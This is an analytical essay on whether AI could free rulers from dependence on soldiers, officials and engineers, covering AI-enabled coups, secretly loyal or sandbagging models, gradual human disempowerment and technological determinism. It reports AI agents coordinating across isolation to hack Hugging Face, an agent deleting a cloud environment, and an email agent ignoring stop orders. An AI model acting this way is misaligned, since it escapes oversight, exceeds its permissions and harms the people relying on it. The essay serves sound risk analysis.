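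Yang argues in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that better algorithms, more computing power and more data are not enough to solve the problem. This is a reasonable reading of an experiment on censored posts, but it is less convincing for software that uses data on people's behavior, foreign text and records of past uprisings. A harder limit may be that people often do not know what would make them protest. A woman who has never considered protesting cannot reveal in advance what she will do if the police arrest her cousin.

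A ruler who cannot foresee every uprising can still keep power by defeating those that surprise him. Suppose an unforeseen revolt breaks out once every 50 years on average and the regime crushes nine in ten. The regime then has a 0.2% risk of falling to such a revolt each year, and about a 14% chance of surviving them all for 1,000 years. If it crushed 99 in 100, that chance would be about 82%. Better forecasts would make surprise revolts rarer, but surviving one would still depend on whether soldiers and police obeyed orders.

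## Can a ruler replace the people who carry out orders?

Past rulers needed soldiers, police and clerks to arrest opponents, collect taxes and read police files, and those people could refuse. Pay, indoctrination and fear kept most of them obedient most of the time, but a ruler could never be certain they would obey. If machines could do the work instead, a regime would no longer have one of the main weaknesses that have ended other regimes.

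The Russian monarchy fell in March 1917 after soldiers refused to shoot protesters. Strikes and bread shortages had brought crowds into the streets of Petrograd, then the capital, and Tsar Nicholas II ordered his commander there to end the disorder. On Sunday 11 March, men of the Volynsky Regiment fired into the crowds and killed dozens of people. The next morning a detachment of the regiment, led by Sergeant Timofei Kirpichnikov, refused to go out again and killed its commanding officer. The mutineers went from barracks to barracks, and by evening tens of thousands of soldiers had joined them. Nicholas abdicated on 15 March on the advice of his generals. His secret police had informers among the revolutionaries and had warned of unrest over food, but he no longer had troops in the capital who would suppress it.

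Refusal can spread through an army the way protest spreads through a crowd in Granovetter's model. A soldier who disobeys alone may face a firing squad, but he is probably safe if the whole garrison disobeys with him. An army that looks reliable can therefore dissolve within a day.

Civil servants can refuse orders too. When rebel troops seized Berlin in March 1920, senior officials would not take orders from the rebels' leader, Wolfgang Kapp, and the central bank would not give him money. Workers went on strike across the country, and Kapp gave up after four days.

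### The loyalty–competence trade-off

Rulers want servants who are both able and loyal, but ability makes a disloyal servant more dangerous. A general who wins wars also has the skill and the following to stage a coup. Political scientists call this the loyalty–competence trade-off. Many dictators have preferred loyalty, and the philosopher Hannah Arendt wrote that totalitarian rulers replaced talented people with "crackpots and fools". This preference can weaken an army. During the purges of the late 1930s, Stalin's police killed three of the Soviet Union's five marshals and thousands of other officers. When the Red Army invaded Finland in 1939, it lost more than 100,000 men against a much smaller army, and historians usually count the purges among the reasons.

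A simple model with invented numbers shows why the choice is hard. A ruler depends on one chief lieutenant and faces one serious crisis in ten years. If c is the chance that the lieutenant handles the crisis and b is the yearly chance that he overthrows the ruler, the ruler's chance of still being in power after ten years is

c × (1 − b)^10

| Lieutenant | Chance of handling the crisis | Yearly chance of a successful betrayal | Ruler still in power after ten years |
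|---|---|---|---|
| Able general | 95% | 2% | 78% |
| Loyal mediocrity | 80% | 0.1% | 79% |
| Machine as able as the general and as loyal as the mediocrity | 95% | 0.1% | 94% |

The two human lieutenants are about equally risky, and the machine would be much safer than either. Even so, a ruler with a 94% chance of surviving each decade would have only about a 0.2% chance of lasting 1,000 years.

In *Foreign Affairs*, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier describe two ways AI might free dictators from this trade-off. A dictator could use AI to watch subordinates so closely that they dare not shirk or plot, or he could use it to replace them. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) summarises their argument.

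### Watching officials

Rulers have usually relied on informants, who have interests of their own, to learn what distant officials are doing. Software can instead detect when an official starts spending more or meeting different people. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, points out that civil servants can resist abuses of power partly because politicians cannot fully observe what they think or do. AI is making both easier to observe by combining records that governments once kept in separate systems, which lets leaders identify and punish large numbers of officials they consider disloyal.

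China's Zero Trust system shows both the power of this method and the resistance it can meet. It compared records from more than 150 government databases to find corrupt officials. Chen reported in *Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off* that it evaluated the work and personal lives of millions of government workers and helped catch 8,721 of them for offences including embezzlement and nepotism, although the authorities had restricted it to 30 counties and cities.

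The system could not punish anyone by itself. People made the final decision in every case, according to Futurism's *Did it work too well?*. One researcher on the project said the AI was usually right but explained its findings poorly, so a person had to work closely with it. Officials resisted the system, and local governments began to roll it back in 2019. Gunitsky thinks it probably worked too well for the liking of the bureaucrats it monitored.

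China's leaders could do without 8,721 officials but still needed local government, which had to help run the system that was investigating it. The episode suggests that subordinates can resist surveillance while their ruler still needs them. It is weaker evidence that they can keep resisting, because China's leaders have since tried such surveillance again. In January 2025 investigators in Zhejiang province detained an administrator of state assets after AI flagged suspicious bidding for public projects. The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* reports that he had taken hundreds of thousands of yuan from bidders to bribe the committees that reviewed their tenders.

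Local officials still supply much of the information that AI-driven security systems use. RAND's *The Future of China's AI-Driven Internal Security* concludes that these systems move weaknesses around without removing them. Officials still have strong reasons to manipulate the data, and the failure of a central platform can affect everything connected to it.

### Replacing officials

A ruler who replaces an official with a machine no longer has to watch that official. Margarita Simonyan, the head of the Russian state broadcaster RT, has said that some of its news anchors do not exist, need no salary and will never be arrested. Gunitsky adds that such anchors will never run onto a live news broadcast with an anti-war sign, as Marina Ovsyannikova did in Russia in 2022.

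Machines have already taken over much of censorship. Chinese platforms once relied on staff to read and delete posts, and a censor might have let one through out of sympathy. But by 2023 the country had 1.05 billion internet users, far too many for manual review alone. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), WeChat, Weibo and Douyin now use AI to scan text, images and video and can block material before it spreads.

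Some governments have much larger plans. Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half or slightly more of the country's officials. In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. These are ambitions, and a government could automate much of its paperwork without replacing any soldiers.

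### Engineers and foreign suppliers

Gunitsky and Schneier object that AI systems need people to build, maintain and retrain them. A dictator who automates his government therefore needs fewer people, but he still depends on engineers whose work is too technical for him to judge. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Praetorian Guard, the Roman soldiers who protected emperors and sometimes chose new ones.

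The engineers could betray a ruler without using force. They decide which threats he hears about and can change how the software selects people for arrest. During a coup, they could delay an alert by a few hours or let a face-recognition system fail. Gunitsky and Schneier compare this with the fall of the emperor Nero, whose guards abandoned him for a rival and did not need to kill him.

If the machine's engineers in the model above have the same 2% yearly chance of overthrowing the ruler as the able general, the ruler's chance of surviving ten years falls from 94% to 77%, slightly worse than with the loyal mediocrity. He could reduce the risk by dividing the work among rival teams or using one AI system to check another. But he would still need someone he trusted to tell him whether the checks worked.

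Russia's government already treats IT workers as hard to replace. When they began leaving the country after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, it offered them conscription deferments and subsidised mortgages and exempted their employers from taxes. It also excused IT workers from the mobilisation that September. A regime has to keep many engineers, even if it needs only a few, because it cannot know in advance which ones it will need.

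Most autocracies cannot build the most advanced AI and will have to rent it. The American companies OpenAI and Oracle, for example, will operate the UAE's giant new data centre in Abu Dhabi. Renting can be dangerous, as Gunitsky illustrates with an American order of June 2026 that barred the export of Anthropic's two most advanced models to foreigners. The company shut the models off for everyone until the government lifted the restriction at the end of the month. A ruler whose police depended on one of them would have lost access to it without warning. Yet some rulers have preferred foreign guards, such as the Byzantine emperors' Varangians, because outsiders have fewer ties to local rivals.

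A supplier can also cut off a user whose work it disapproves of, but it may not notice the work for a long time. Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) describes an intelligence operation, apparently aligned with the Chinese government, that used Anthropic's Claude to compile files on religious leaders and Tibetan groups. The misuse ran from December 2025 to August 2026.

Open models weaken the objection about suppliers, because nobody can withdraw a copy that a government already runs on its own computers. Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* (2026) points out that Chinese developers let anyone download and modify many of their models. A government running one would still need chips, electricity and people who understood the model, and it would fall behind if it could not obtain newer models.

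Dependence on engineers limits a ruler, but it may do little to protect his subjects. While the soldiers in Petrograd had relatives in the bread queues, a few engineers in a guarded data centre may never see the people their software selects for arrest. Because there are few of them, the ruler can also easily afford to pay them well. If they did turn on him, they might just install another ruler, as the Praetorian Guard often did.

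### Seeing is not enforcing

A government that identifies an opponent still has to act. The political scientist Jie Lian argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (2026) that autocrats still rely on coercion, and that the people who carry it out can shirk, defect or disobey.

In Astrakhan, in southern Russia, a pensioner wrote "No to War" in red marker on buildings, and the authorities identified him from surveillance footage. Global Voices reports that he received three years of restricted freedom. Cameras helped to find him, but a court had to sentence him and officers have to enforce the sentence. That is easy to do for one man. If a hundred thousand people do the same thing in a week, software may identify them all, but the police still have to arrest them, and some officers will have friends among them.

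Lian's argument fits the events of January 2026 in Iran, where the authorities could identify many protesters but regained the streets only by shooting. Those events also show the limit of relying on armed men to refuse orders, because enough of them obeyed. AI could make such men more obedient even if it never replaced them. A commander who can read his soldiers' messages may find a potential mutineer like Kirpichnikov before that soldier speaks to the rest of the unit.

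The argument would be much weaker if machines could also make the arrests and do the shooting. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, worries that even in democracies, a handful of people could operate an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*.

### How AI could make a coup possible

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine what would happen if AI could do all of this work. They consider AI far more capable than anything available when they wrote. It would surpass the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and could control robots able to replace soldiers. They describe three ways such AI could let one person or a small group seize a country, including an established democracy.

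A president could demand that automated forces obey the commander-in-chief. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody has settled which takes priority when the two conflict, so the robots sometimes obey illegal orders. The president would not need to automate the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. After the coup, AI workers could replace strikers, and eventually even the supporters who helped the president seize power.

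The head of an AI company could order its AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. That generation would build the same loyalty into its successors, and years later an army might buy one of them. The army could test the model thoroughly and still find nothing, because it would behave well until the company head gave the order. Researchers have already trained simple "sleeper agents" that conceal their aims in this way. Forethought judged in 2025 that it would be very hard to corrupt a major model unnoticed, because so many people would have to do the work. If AI did the research itself, those people would no longer be there to notice.

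A small group might have exclusive access to AI much stronger than anyone else's. Costs are rising, and a company that automates its own research could pull far ahead of its rivals. Its executives could restrict the best models to themselves, citing security, and use them to plan a takeover, design weapons in secret or hack into robots the army already owns. Those robots might share software flaws, so one method of attack could work on many of them.

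These dangers can reinforce one another. A secretly loyal model could perform badly on tests to hide its abilities from outsiders and could give misleading advice to its master's opponents.

The possibility of hidden loyalties also supports Gunitsky and Schneier's warning, since a dictator who bought such a system could lose his country to the company that sold it. But Forethought counts the leaders of AI projects among the most likely plotters. They are much better placed than a traditional dictator to judge their engineers' work, so the objection that a ruler cannot understand his own machines applies less to them.

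The plotters' main difficulty may come before the machines are ready, while they still need people to build and deploy them. Those people may foresee the consequences, as China's officials did with Zero Trust. Forethought replies that each step could have an ordinary justification, such as efficiency or an approaching war.

### Can AI maintain itself?

Much of the disagreement depends on whether AI will eventually maintain itself. Gunitsky expects it to need human staff "at least for the foreseeable future", though he mentions a prominent AI researcher who was convinced it would soon be fully autonomous.

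AI already does some maintenance work, but its mistakes can be serious. In *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, Huang (2026) describes an AI coding tool at Amazon that decided to delete and rebuild a cloud environment, causing a 13-hour outage at the company's cloud business. A ruler who had dismissed his engineers might have nobody to repair such damage. But OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Forethought noted in 2025 that many researchers and industry leaders thought AI could plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years. A ruler's dependence on human engineers could therefore end soon.

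Running a state without engineers would require far greater reliability. If maintaining a police system took 1,000 essential tasks a year and AI did each one correctly 99.9% of the time, the chance of a year without a mistake would be only about 37%. That may be good enough if the AI can repair its own mistakes, but some failures could disable the systems that do the repairs.

Maintenance also includes physical work, such as replacing chips and fixing power lines. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. But it accepts that robots would have to improve significantly to match people at every task. A regime that controlled the world could make maintenance easier by freezing its technology, but a regime with rivals would have to keep improving its technology.

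The objection that a ruler still needs engineers to maintain the machines is therefore strong in 2026. It is weak as a claim about what AI can never do, because Gunitsky and Schneier do not show that machines cannot learn to maintain other machines.

### Would the machines obey?

A ruler who no longer needed engineers would still depend on the machines, and developers cannot yet guarantee what their models will do. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. War on the Rocks' *Humanity’s Promethean Gap with AI* notes that some agents took steps they expected would end their own runs to pass information to others. OpenAI attributed much of the behaviour to agents seeking a good test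 score by unintended means, which suggests that machines could disobey a commander without any wish to rebel.

Smaller failures also show how hard it can be to stop an AI agent once it has started. Huang describes a researcher at Meta who let an agent sort her email. It began deleting messages in bulk and kept going despite her repeated instructions to stop, until she shut the program down by hand. Huang argues that people often approve a general task or a series of small steps without seeing where they will lead. A ruler who gave an automated police force a broad order to prevent unrest could make the same mistake on a national scale.

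The usual ways of controlling subordinates would not help a ruler much with AI. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that even the strictest authoritarian state will struggle to hold autonomous AI to account, because sanctions do not deter it. This understates a ruler's options, since he could retrain or delete a system that disobeyed, though he could do so safely only if he had a replacement.

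Disobedient machines would not necessarily protect the public. Soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd usually do so to spare it. A machine that misreads an order might spare the crowd, or it might kill more people than the ruler wanted. Some of OpenAI's agents declined to join what one called "clearly infrastructure hacking", and a developer could train military AI to refuse unlawful orders. But a would-be dictator would have a strong reason to remove that training. Copies of one model would also tend to make the same choice, so his forces might all refuse or all obey.

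### How to tell when rulers no longer need people

The share of officials a government has replaced would be weak evidence that it can do without them, because the few who remain might be able to bring it down. Better evidence would be an AI system that ran for several years without human experts, replaced its own hardware, withstood determined attacks and kept working after foreign suppliers cut off chips and updates.

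To replace police and soldiers, a ruler would need machines that could put down a large uprising on one person's orders, with nobody in between able to stop them. A government that kept functioning while its technicians, police and soldiers were all on strike would nearly prove that a ruler can do without them. It would not prove that its rule was permanent, because the machines would have to remain reliable and under the ruler's control.

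Rulers' spending may give an earlier sign, because they have the strongest reasons to know whom they depend on and they pay those people accordingly. If autocrats stopped courting programmers and let their soldiers' pay fall behind, without fear of the consequences, that would suggest they no longer needed either group. Russia was still excusing IT workers from the front in 2022, and Iran's government still had men with machine guns patrolling the streets in pick-up trucks in November 2026.

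## Would people whom a regime no longer needs be enslaved or killed?

A ruler whose machines could do all the state's work, including policing and fighting, would have no practical use for most of the population. Some writers fear that such a ruler, or the machines themselves, would then enslave or kill people. But slave owners keep slaves alive for their labour, so a ruler who has no use for people's labour has little reason to enslave them, and may have little reason to keep them alive either.

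### Why landowners coerced workers

Slavery and serfdom lasted for centuries in many places, although landowners could in principle have hired workers instead. In *The Causes of Slavery* (1969), the economist Evsey Domar argued that forced labour tends to arise where land is plentiful and workers are scarce. His main example was Russia. From the late fifteenth century, the rulers of Moscow fought long wars against Poland-Lithuania, Sweden and the Crimean Tatars, and they paid many of their soldiers with land. The land was worth little without peasants to farm it, and peasants were leaving for newly conquered territory along the Volga. Between 1550 and 1650, the government gradually took away their right to move, and free peasants became serfs.

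Suppose a peasant family can grow 100 bushels of grain a year on free land and needs 40 to live. A landowner who wants to hire the family must offer at least 100 bushels, which leaves him nothing. If he can stop the family from leaving, he can take up to 60.

Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work can never all coexist, though any two of them can. The American North had free land and free farmers but no large class of idle landowners, while the South had free land and planters who used slaves. The combination a country gets depends on politics, because landowners need a government that will stop workers from leaving.

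Scarce labour does not always lead to serfdom. The Black Death killed a large part of England's population after 1348, yet serfdom there did not recover. Domar had no good economic explanation and suspected that the landowners were too divided to demand serfdom.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, offer a model that can account for both outcomes. An employer can spend money on "guns", their shorthand for anything that makes it more painful to refuse a job, from armed guards to the confiscation of identity papers. A worker accepts the job if

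w − c ≥ u − g

Here w is the worker's expected pay minus any expected punishment, c is the cost of the effort, u is the value of the worker's best alternative, and g is the harm the worker suffers by refusing. If the alternative is worth 10 and the effort costs 3, an employer without guns must pay 13. Guns that make refusal worse by 6 lower the necessary wage to 7, so they are worth buying if they cost less than 6.

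In this model, employers use more coercion when the work is more valuable to them and less when workers have better alternatives. A shortage of workers can therefore increase or reduce coercion, because it raises both the price of what workers produce and what they could earn elsewhere. Western European peasants had the alternative of leaving for the towns. In Eastern Europe, where serfdom spread as populations fell, Acemoglu and Wolitzky think the higher price of farm goods probably mattered more than workers' alternatives.

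Klein and Ogilvie tested the theory in *Was Domar Right?*, using data on 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia in 1757. Landlords used more coercion where there was more land per worker, although the effect weakened as land became more plentiful. All these villages already had serfdom, so the result concerns how harsh serfdom was rather than how it began.

### When a machine costs less than a slave's food

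Domar also described how forced labour can end. In a society without technical progress, the population may grow until an extra family adds only the 40 bushels it needs to live. A free family then costs a landowner no more than an enslaved one and is less trouble, so owning people "becomes pointless". He still needs workers, however. If a machine could do a family's work for 10 bushels a year, he would have no economic reason to enslave the family or to employ it, because either would cost him 40.

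Even if machines were better than people at everything, human labour could still have some value. Computers and robots might be scarce and have more valuable uses, which would leave some jobs for people. But wages in those jobs could be too low to live on.

Technology that replaces only part of the work can instead make forced labour more profitable. Domar's example is Eli Whitney's cotton gin, which separated cotton fibre from seed and greatly increased the profits of slavery in the American South. A regime that had automated its offices might still need miners, or builders for its data centres. AI would have put many people out of work, and in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, workers whom employers still want face more coercion when their alternatives are worse. The danger of forced labour may therefore be greatest shortly before machines can do everything.

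Some motives for enslaving people have little to do with the cost of labour. Russian landowners in the early nineteenth century owed their social standing partly to the number of "souls" they owned. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite International Labour Organization figures in which 14% of the world's forced labourers were classed as sex workers. Enslavement for status or sexual exploitation could continue after full automation, but neither motive gives a ruler a reason to enslave a whole population.

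### Losing the power to refuse

People whose labour has no value cannot gain anything by withholding it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could lose control of its future through this loss of bargaining power, without a coup or a rebellion by machines. People influence society deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy, but companies and governments also serve people because they cannot function without them. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever existed without it.

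In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI did the work, most people would lose their wages, and companies would have less reason to make what those people want. A government that taxed AI companies would no longer need a productive, educated population. If its security forces were also automated, it would have less to fear from public anger.

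Culture could also change. Ideologies that destroyed their own followers have usually died out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading an ideology no matter how much it harmed people.

An obvious remedy is to tax AI profits and share the money. Kulveit and colleagues object that this moves the problem from the economy to the state. People who once funded the government would depend on it for their income, which would shift power from them to the government.

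Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild and a harsh version of the outcome. In the mild version, people grow richer while their share of economic decisions shrinks towards zero. In the harsh version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford necessities. They think this could plausibly lead to human extinction, even if nobody intends it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse. People who see their influence slipping may organise, and the conflict could slow AI or change its direction. This is a good reason to reject any claim that the process is unstoppable. But strikes work by withholding labour, so resistance is more likely to succeed before AI has replaced most workers.

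### What oil states show

No state has yet been able to do without workers, but some governments get most of their revenue from oil. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) use these governments as a guide to what AI might do. They argue that states and companies invest in people because people earn them money and can threaten their hold on power. A government with oil revenue needs its citizens' taxes less, so it has less reason to pay for schools and roads. The theory of the resource curse, which the economist Paul Krugman calls familiar but controversial, holds that countries rich in natural resources tend to do worse than others in the long run.

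Oil does not always lead to neglect. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109.

The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences to the threat of revolt. Rulers who fear an uprising spend oil money on welfare, while those who feel safe can keep it. Oman's sultan, for example, took power in 1970 during a rebellion. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine cite Eibl and Hertog's work but doubt that fear would restrain a ruler with advanced AI, who could detect plots early and use cheap drones against a crowd. They also expect AI to be worse than oil because it could replace officials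 and soldiers and would never run out.

Norway shares its oil wealth through a state fund that was worth over $300,000 per person in 2025. It had a stable democracy, an honest civil service and working courts before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a study which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries with fairly strong democracies did not. A society that wants to share the wealth from AI would therefore do well to strengthen its institutions before the money arrives.

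Oil states offer better evidence for neglect than for enslavement or mass killing. Equatorial Guinea's government has left most of its people poor but has not tried to exterminate them. As Domar's argument would suggest, several Gulf monarchies coerced the people whose work they wanted. They long tied migrant workers to a single employer while supporting citizens whose labour they hardly needed.

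### Pensioners and shareholders

Rich countries support millions of pensioners who will never work again, so people do not automatically lose support when they stop being useful. But pensioners have votes and savings, and they live among workers who love them and expect to grow old themselves. If nobody's work mattered, everyone would depend on the law and on the goodwill of whoever controlled the machines.

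People could also live on income from shares and land, as many pensioners do. They might become very rich and still lose most of their influence. Suppose people own the whole economy today, their wealth grows by 15% a year, and the economy grows by 20% a year because AI systems reinvest more of what they earn. After 50 years, people would be about a thousand times richer but would own only 12% of the economy.

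Many people have little capital. The poorer half of American households owns about 2.5% of household wealth. Property rights also depend on someone enforcing them. Courts protect weak owners today partly because powerful people find the rule of law useful too. An economy run by AI might keep property law for the same reason and still deny people its protection. Colonial governments often protected settlers' property while seizing land from indigenous peoples.

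### Dung's argument

A human ruler may lose control of the machines. The philosopher Leonard Dung (2024), in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. The argument has five premises:

1. People are able to build AI capable of disempowering humanity by 2100. Dung's main evidence is that AI models have kept improving as developers made them larger.
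2. If people can build such AI, they will. It promises enormous profits and military advantages, and cheaper computing will eventually let many groups build it.
3. Some of this AI will be misaligned, because every group would have to get its system right at the first attempt.
4. Some misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity, because power and resources help with almost any goal and people might otherwise switch it off.
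5. If capable AI tries, it will succeed by 2100. This is true almost by definition, because Dung calls an AI "capable" only if it would succeed whenever it tried.

The conclusion follows if all five premises are true, so it is at least as likely as all five being true. If each of the first four has an 80% chance given the ones before it, and the fifth is certain, the conclusion has at least a 41% chance. If the fourth has only a 30% chance, that minimum falls to 15%.

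AI has advanced quickly since 2024, which makes the first two premises easier to accept. But the first is still a strong claim, because it requires an AI that could defeat all its opponents, including people with powerful AI of their own. Dung supports the third premise by noting that many groups may have such AI. The more powerful AIs there are, the harder it would be for one to defeat the rest, unless several joined forces.

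The fourth premise is the weakest. An AI is misaligned if it departs from its designers' aims in any way, and most departures have nothing to do with ruling the world. Dung accepts that an AI with a jumble of competing motives, like a person's, might not seek power. Even an ambitious AI might prefer to bargain if it could lose a lot in a fight. Dung replies that current training methods may produce more single-minded systems, and that a malicious or careless group could build one deliberately.

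The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face give the premise some support, but breaking into a company to do well on a test is still very far from trying to disempower humanity.

### From lost power to extinction

Dung considers extinction the most likely form of disempowerment. An AI would not need people's labour, and it might want the resources they live on or kill them to prevent interference. Sienicki and Sienicki treat extinction as a separate claim that needs its own evidence. People live in many places, and some depend very little on modern infrastructure, so a disaster could kill billions and bring down every government yet leave survivors on remote islands and farms. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain what would kill those survivors too.

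Sienicki and Sienicki also separate catastrophes from slower losses of control:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

A permanent loss may be extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, or the end of human agency. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI causes a catastrophe, a 90% chance of avoiding every permanent loss if it does, and a 5% chance of permanent loss without any catastrophe. The total chance of permanent loss is then 6%, of which the catastrophe accounts for only one percentage point. On these invented figures, most of the danger would come from gradual loss of control, which people could survive.

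A human dictator would be unlikely to cause human extinction, because he would probably want at least his family and allies to live. He could also afford to keep everyone else alive. Giving each of the world's 8.2 billion people $1,000 a year would cost about 7% of the world's current output, or 0.07% if AI made the economy a hundred times larger. But a future ruler could still kill people for reasons unrelated to money or their labour. Nazi Germany murdered millions of Jews even though its war economy was short of workers.

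People may also die because someone else wants their land. In sixteenth-century England, many landowners found sheep more profitable than tenants who grew crops, and Thomas More wrote that sheep were devouring men. Tenants evicted to make room for sheep could at least look for other work. If machines did all the work, people driven off their land might have no way to buy food.

An AI with no concern for people could cause extinction in the same way. If it covered the Earth's surface with factories and power plants, it would destroy the homes of remote survivors without hunting for them. This would provide the mechanism that Sienicki and Sienicki demand, but it requires an AI that has vast industrial power, cares nothing for people and faces nobody able to stop it.

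Loss of bargaining power is therefore the best-supported link between control and these outcomes, although Norway shows that good institutions can limit the harm when a state does not need its people's taxes. Mass enslavement becomes less likely once machines cost less than feeding a worker. Extinction depends mostly on what the ruler or the AI wants, and neither the economics of forced labour nor the record of oil states is enough to predict that.

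## Do technology and competition force societies into total control or destruction?

Technological determinism is the view that technology fixes the form of society, whatever people choose. In its most pessimistic versions, nobody can refuse a powerful technology, because those who refuse it lose to those who adopt it, and the technologies that win lead to total control or ruin. If that is right, human agency must end. The arguments about lock-in, automated force and lost bargaining power do not imply that it must, because each allows a different outcome.

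### A path that nobody chooses

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul gave the idea its classic form in *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954. He used "technique" to mean any method that people adopt for its efficiency, including advertising and police files as well as machines. Once someone finds the most efficient way to do a thing, Ellul argued, others have no real choice but to adopt it, because anyone who uses a worse method falls behind. Police must supervise everyone to be sure of catching criminals, he reasoned, so a country could come to resemble a concentration camp without anyone intending it.

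In a foreword to the English edition, Ellul wrote that his forecast would fail if enough people recognised the threat and decided to assert their freedom.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, allow less room for choice. They run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work. They compare civilisation to a stream flowing into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but not keep it from the valley floor. Much of their evidence comes from independent inventions. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, on different continents. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, they met a civilisation that had developed separately from theirs for over 10,000 years but also had irrigation,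 street grids, money, a monarch and tax officials. Barnett and colleagues conclude that AI able to replace human workers entirely is inevitable, because any country that does without it will quickly fall far behind.

Independent invention is good evidence that no single inventor matters much. It is weaker evidence about what societies could do if they worked together to restrain a technology, because nobody was trying to prevent the telephone's invention.

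In *Technocalvinism*, Drago replies to the essay that people can still influence which technologies arrive first. *Water Above the Ocean* accepts a good deal of technological determinism, but objects that the essay defends its claim about technology at length while offering almost no argument that a highly automated world will be good. *Human agency at stake* grants that automation is inevitable but denies that its inevitability is what limits human agency.

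Automation could therefore be inevitable even if total control is not. Barnett and colleagues expect automation to bring abundance and longer lives, so they do not think it must end in total control. Anyone who thinks it must would also have to claim that a particular technology brings a particular kind of government.

### Expensive weapons and cheap ones

In his October 1945 essay *You and the Atom Bomb*, the novelist George Orwell argued that governments tend towards despotism when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance to resist when it is cheap and simple. Workshops almost anywhere could produce muskets, which helped the American and French revolutions succeed. Tanks and bombers needed heavy industry, which favoured the state. Only five countries could wage a major war in 1939, and by 1945 only three could.

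Orwell expected the atomic bomb to continue this trend. Two or three super-states, unable to conquer one another, would divide the world between them, and their subjects would lose all power to revolt. The result might be an age "as horribly stable as the slave empires of antiquity".

Orwell was right about the superpowers and their long stand-off. But the Los Angeles Times' *Orwell’s 5 greatest essays* (2013) points out that he did not consider what would happen if one of them collapsed. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads when it broke up in 1991, but they did not keep it together. Most European colonies won independence during the same decades, and many more countries were democracies in 2000 than in 1945, although the dominant weapon had never been so expensive. Orwell allowed for exceptions to his rule, but these are very large.

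The bomb was a poor test of the rule in one respect, because no ruler could use it on a crowd in his own capital. A ruler could use an army of drones that way. But rebels can also afford small drones, so we can't tell what the rule predicts until we know how much it will cost to defend against them.

Countries with much the same technology have often had very different governments. An emperor ruled the Aztecs, while a council of nobles governed their neighbours and enemies in Tlaxcala, who grew the same crops and fought with the same weapons. Hernán Cortés, who conquered the Aztecs with the Tlaxcalans' help, compared their government to those of Venice and Genoa. In the early 1970s, North and South Korea were both dictatorships with factories, tanks and secret police. The South has been a democracy since 1987 and now has far more advanced technology than the North.

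Technology limits what rulers can do, since nobody in 1519 could track the movements of everyone in a nation. These examples come from a time when every government needed human soldiers, and automation could narrow the range of possible governments. Still, the examples show that knowing a society's technology has not been enough to predict how its people would be ruled.

Orwell also imagined a bomb as cheap as a bicycle or an alarm clock. He thought it might have ended the centralised police state or plunged the world back into barbarism.

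### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom examines the effects of such a cheap weapon by supposing that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Governments could try to suppress the discovery, but banning nuclear physics would make every physicist wonder why, and some would guess. Extortionists, fanatics and people who were merely curious would destroy many cities. In the more hopeful version, governments confiscate glass and batteries, raid private homes and execute offenders on the spot. Humanity avoided this only because the materials for a real bomb happen to be very hard to make.

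Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left its "semi-anarchic default condition".

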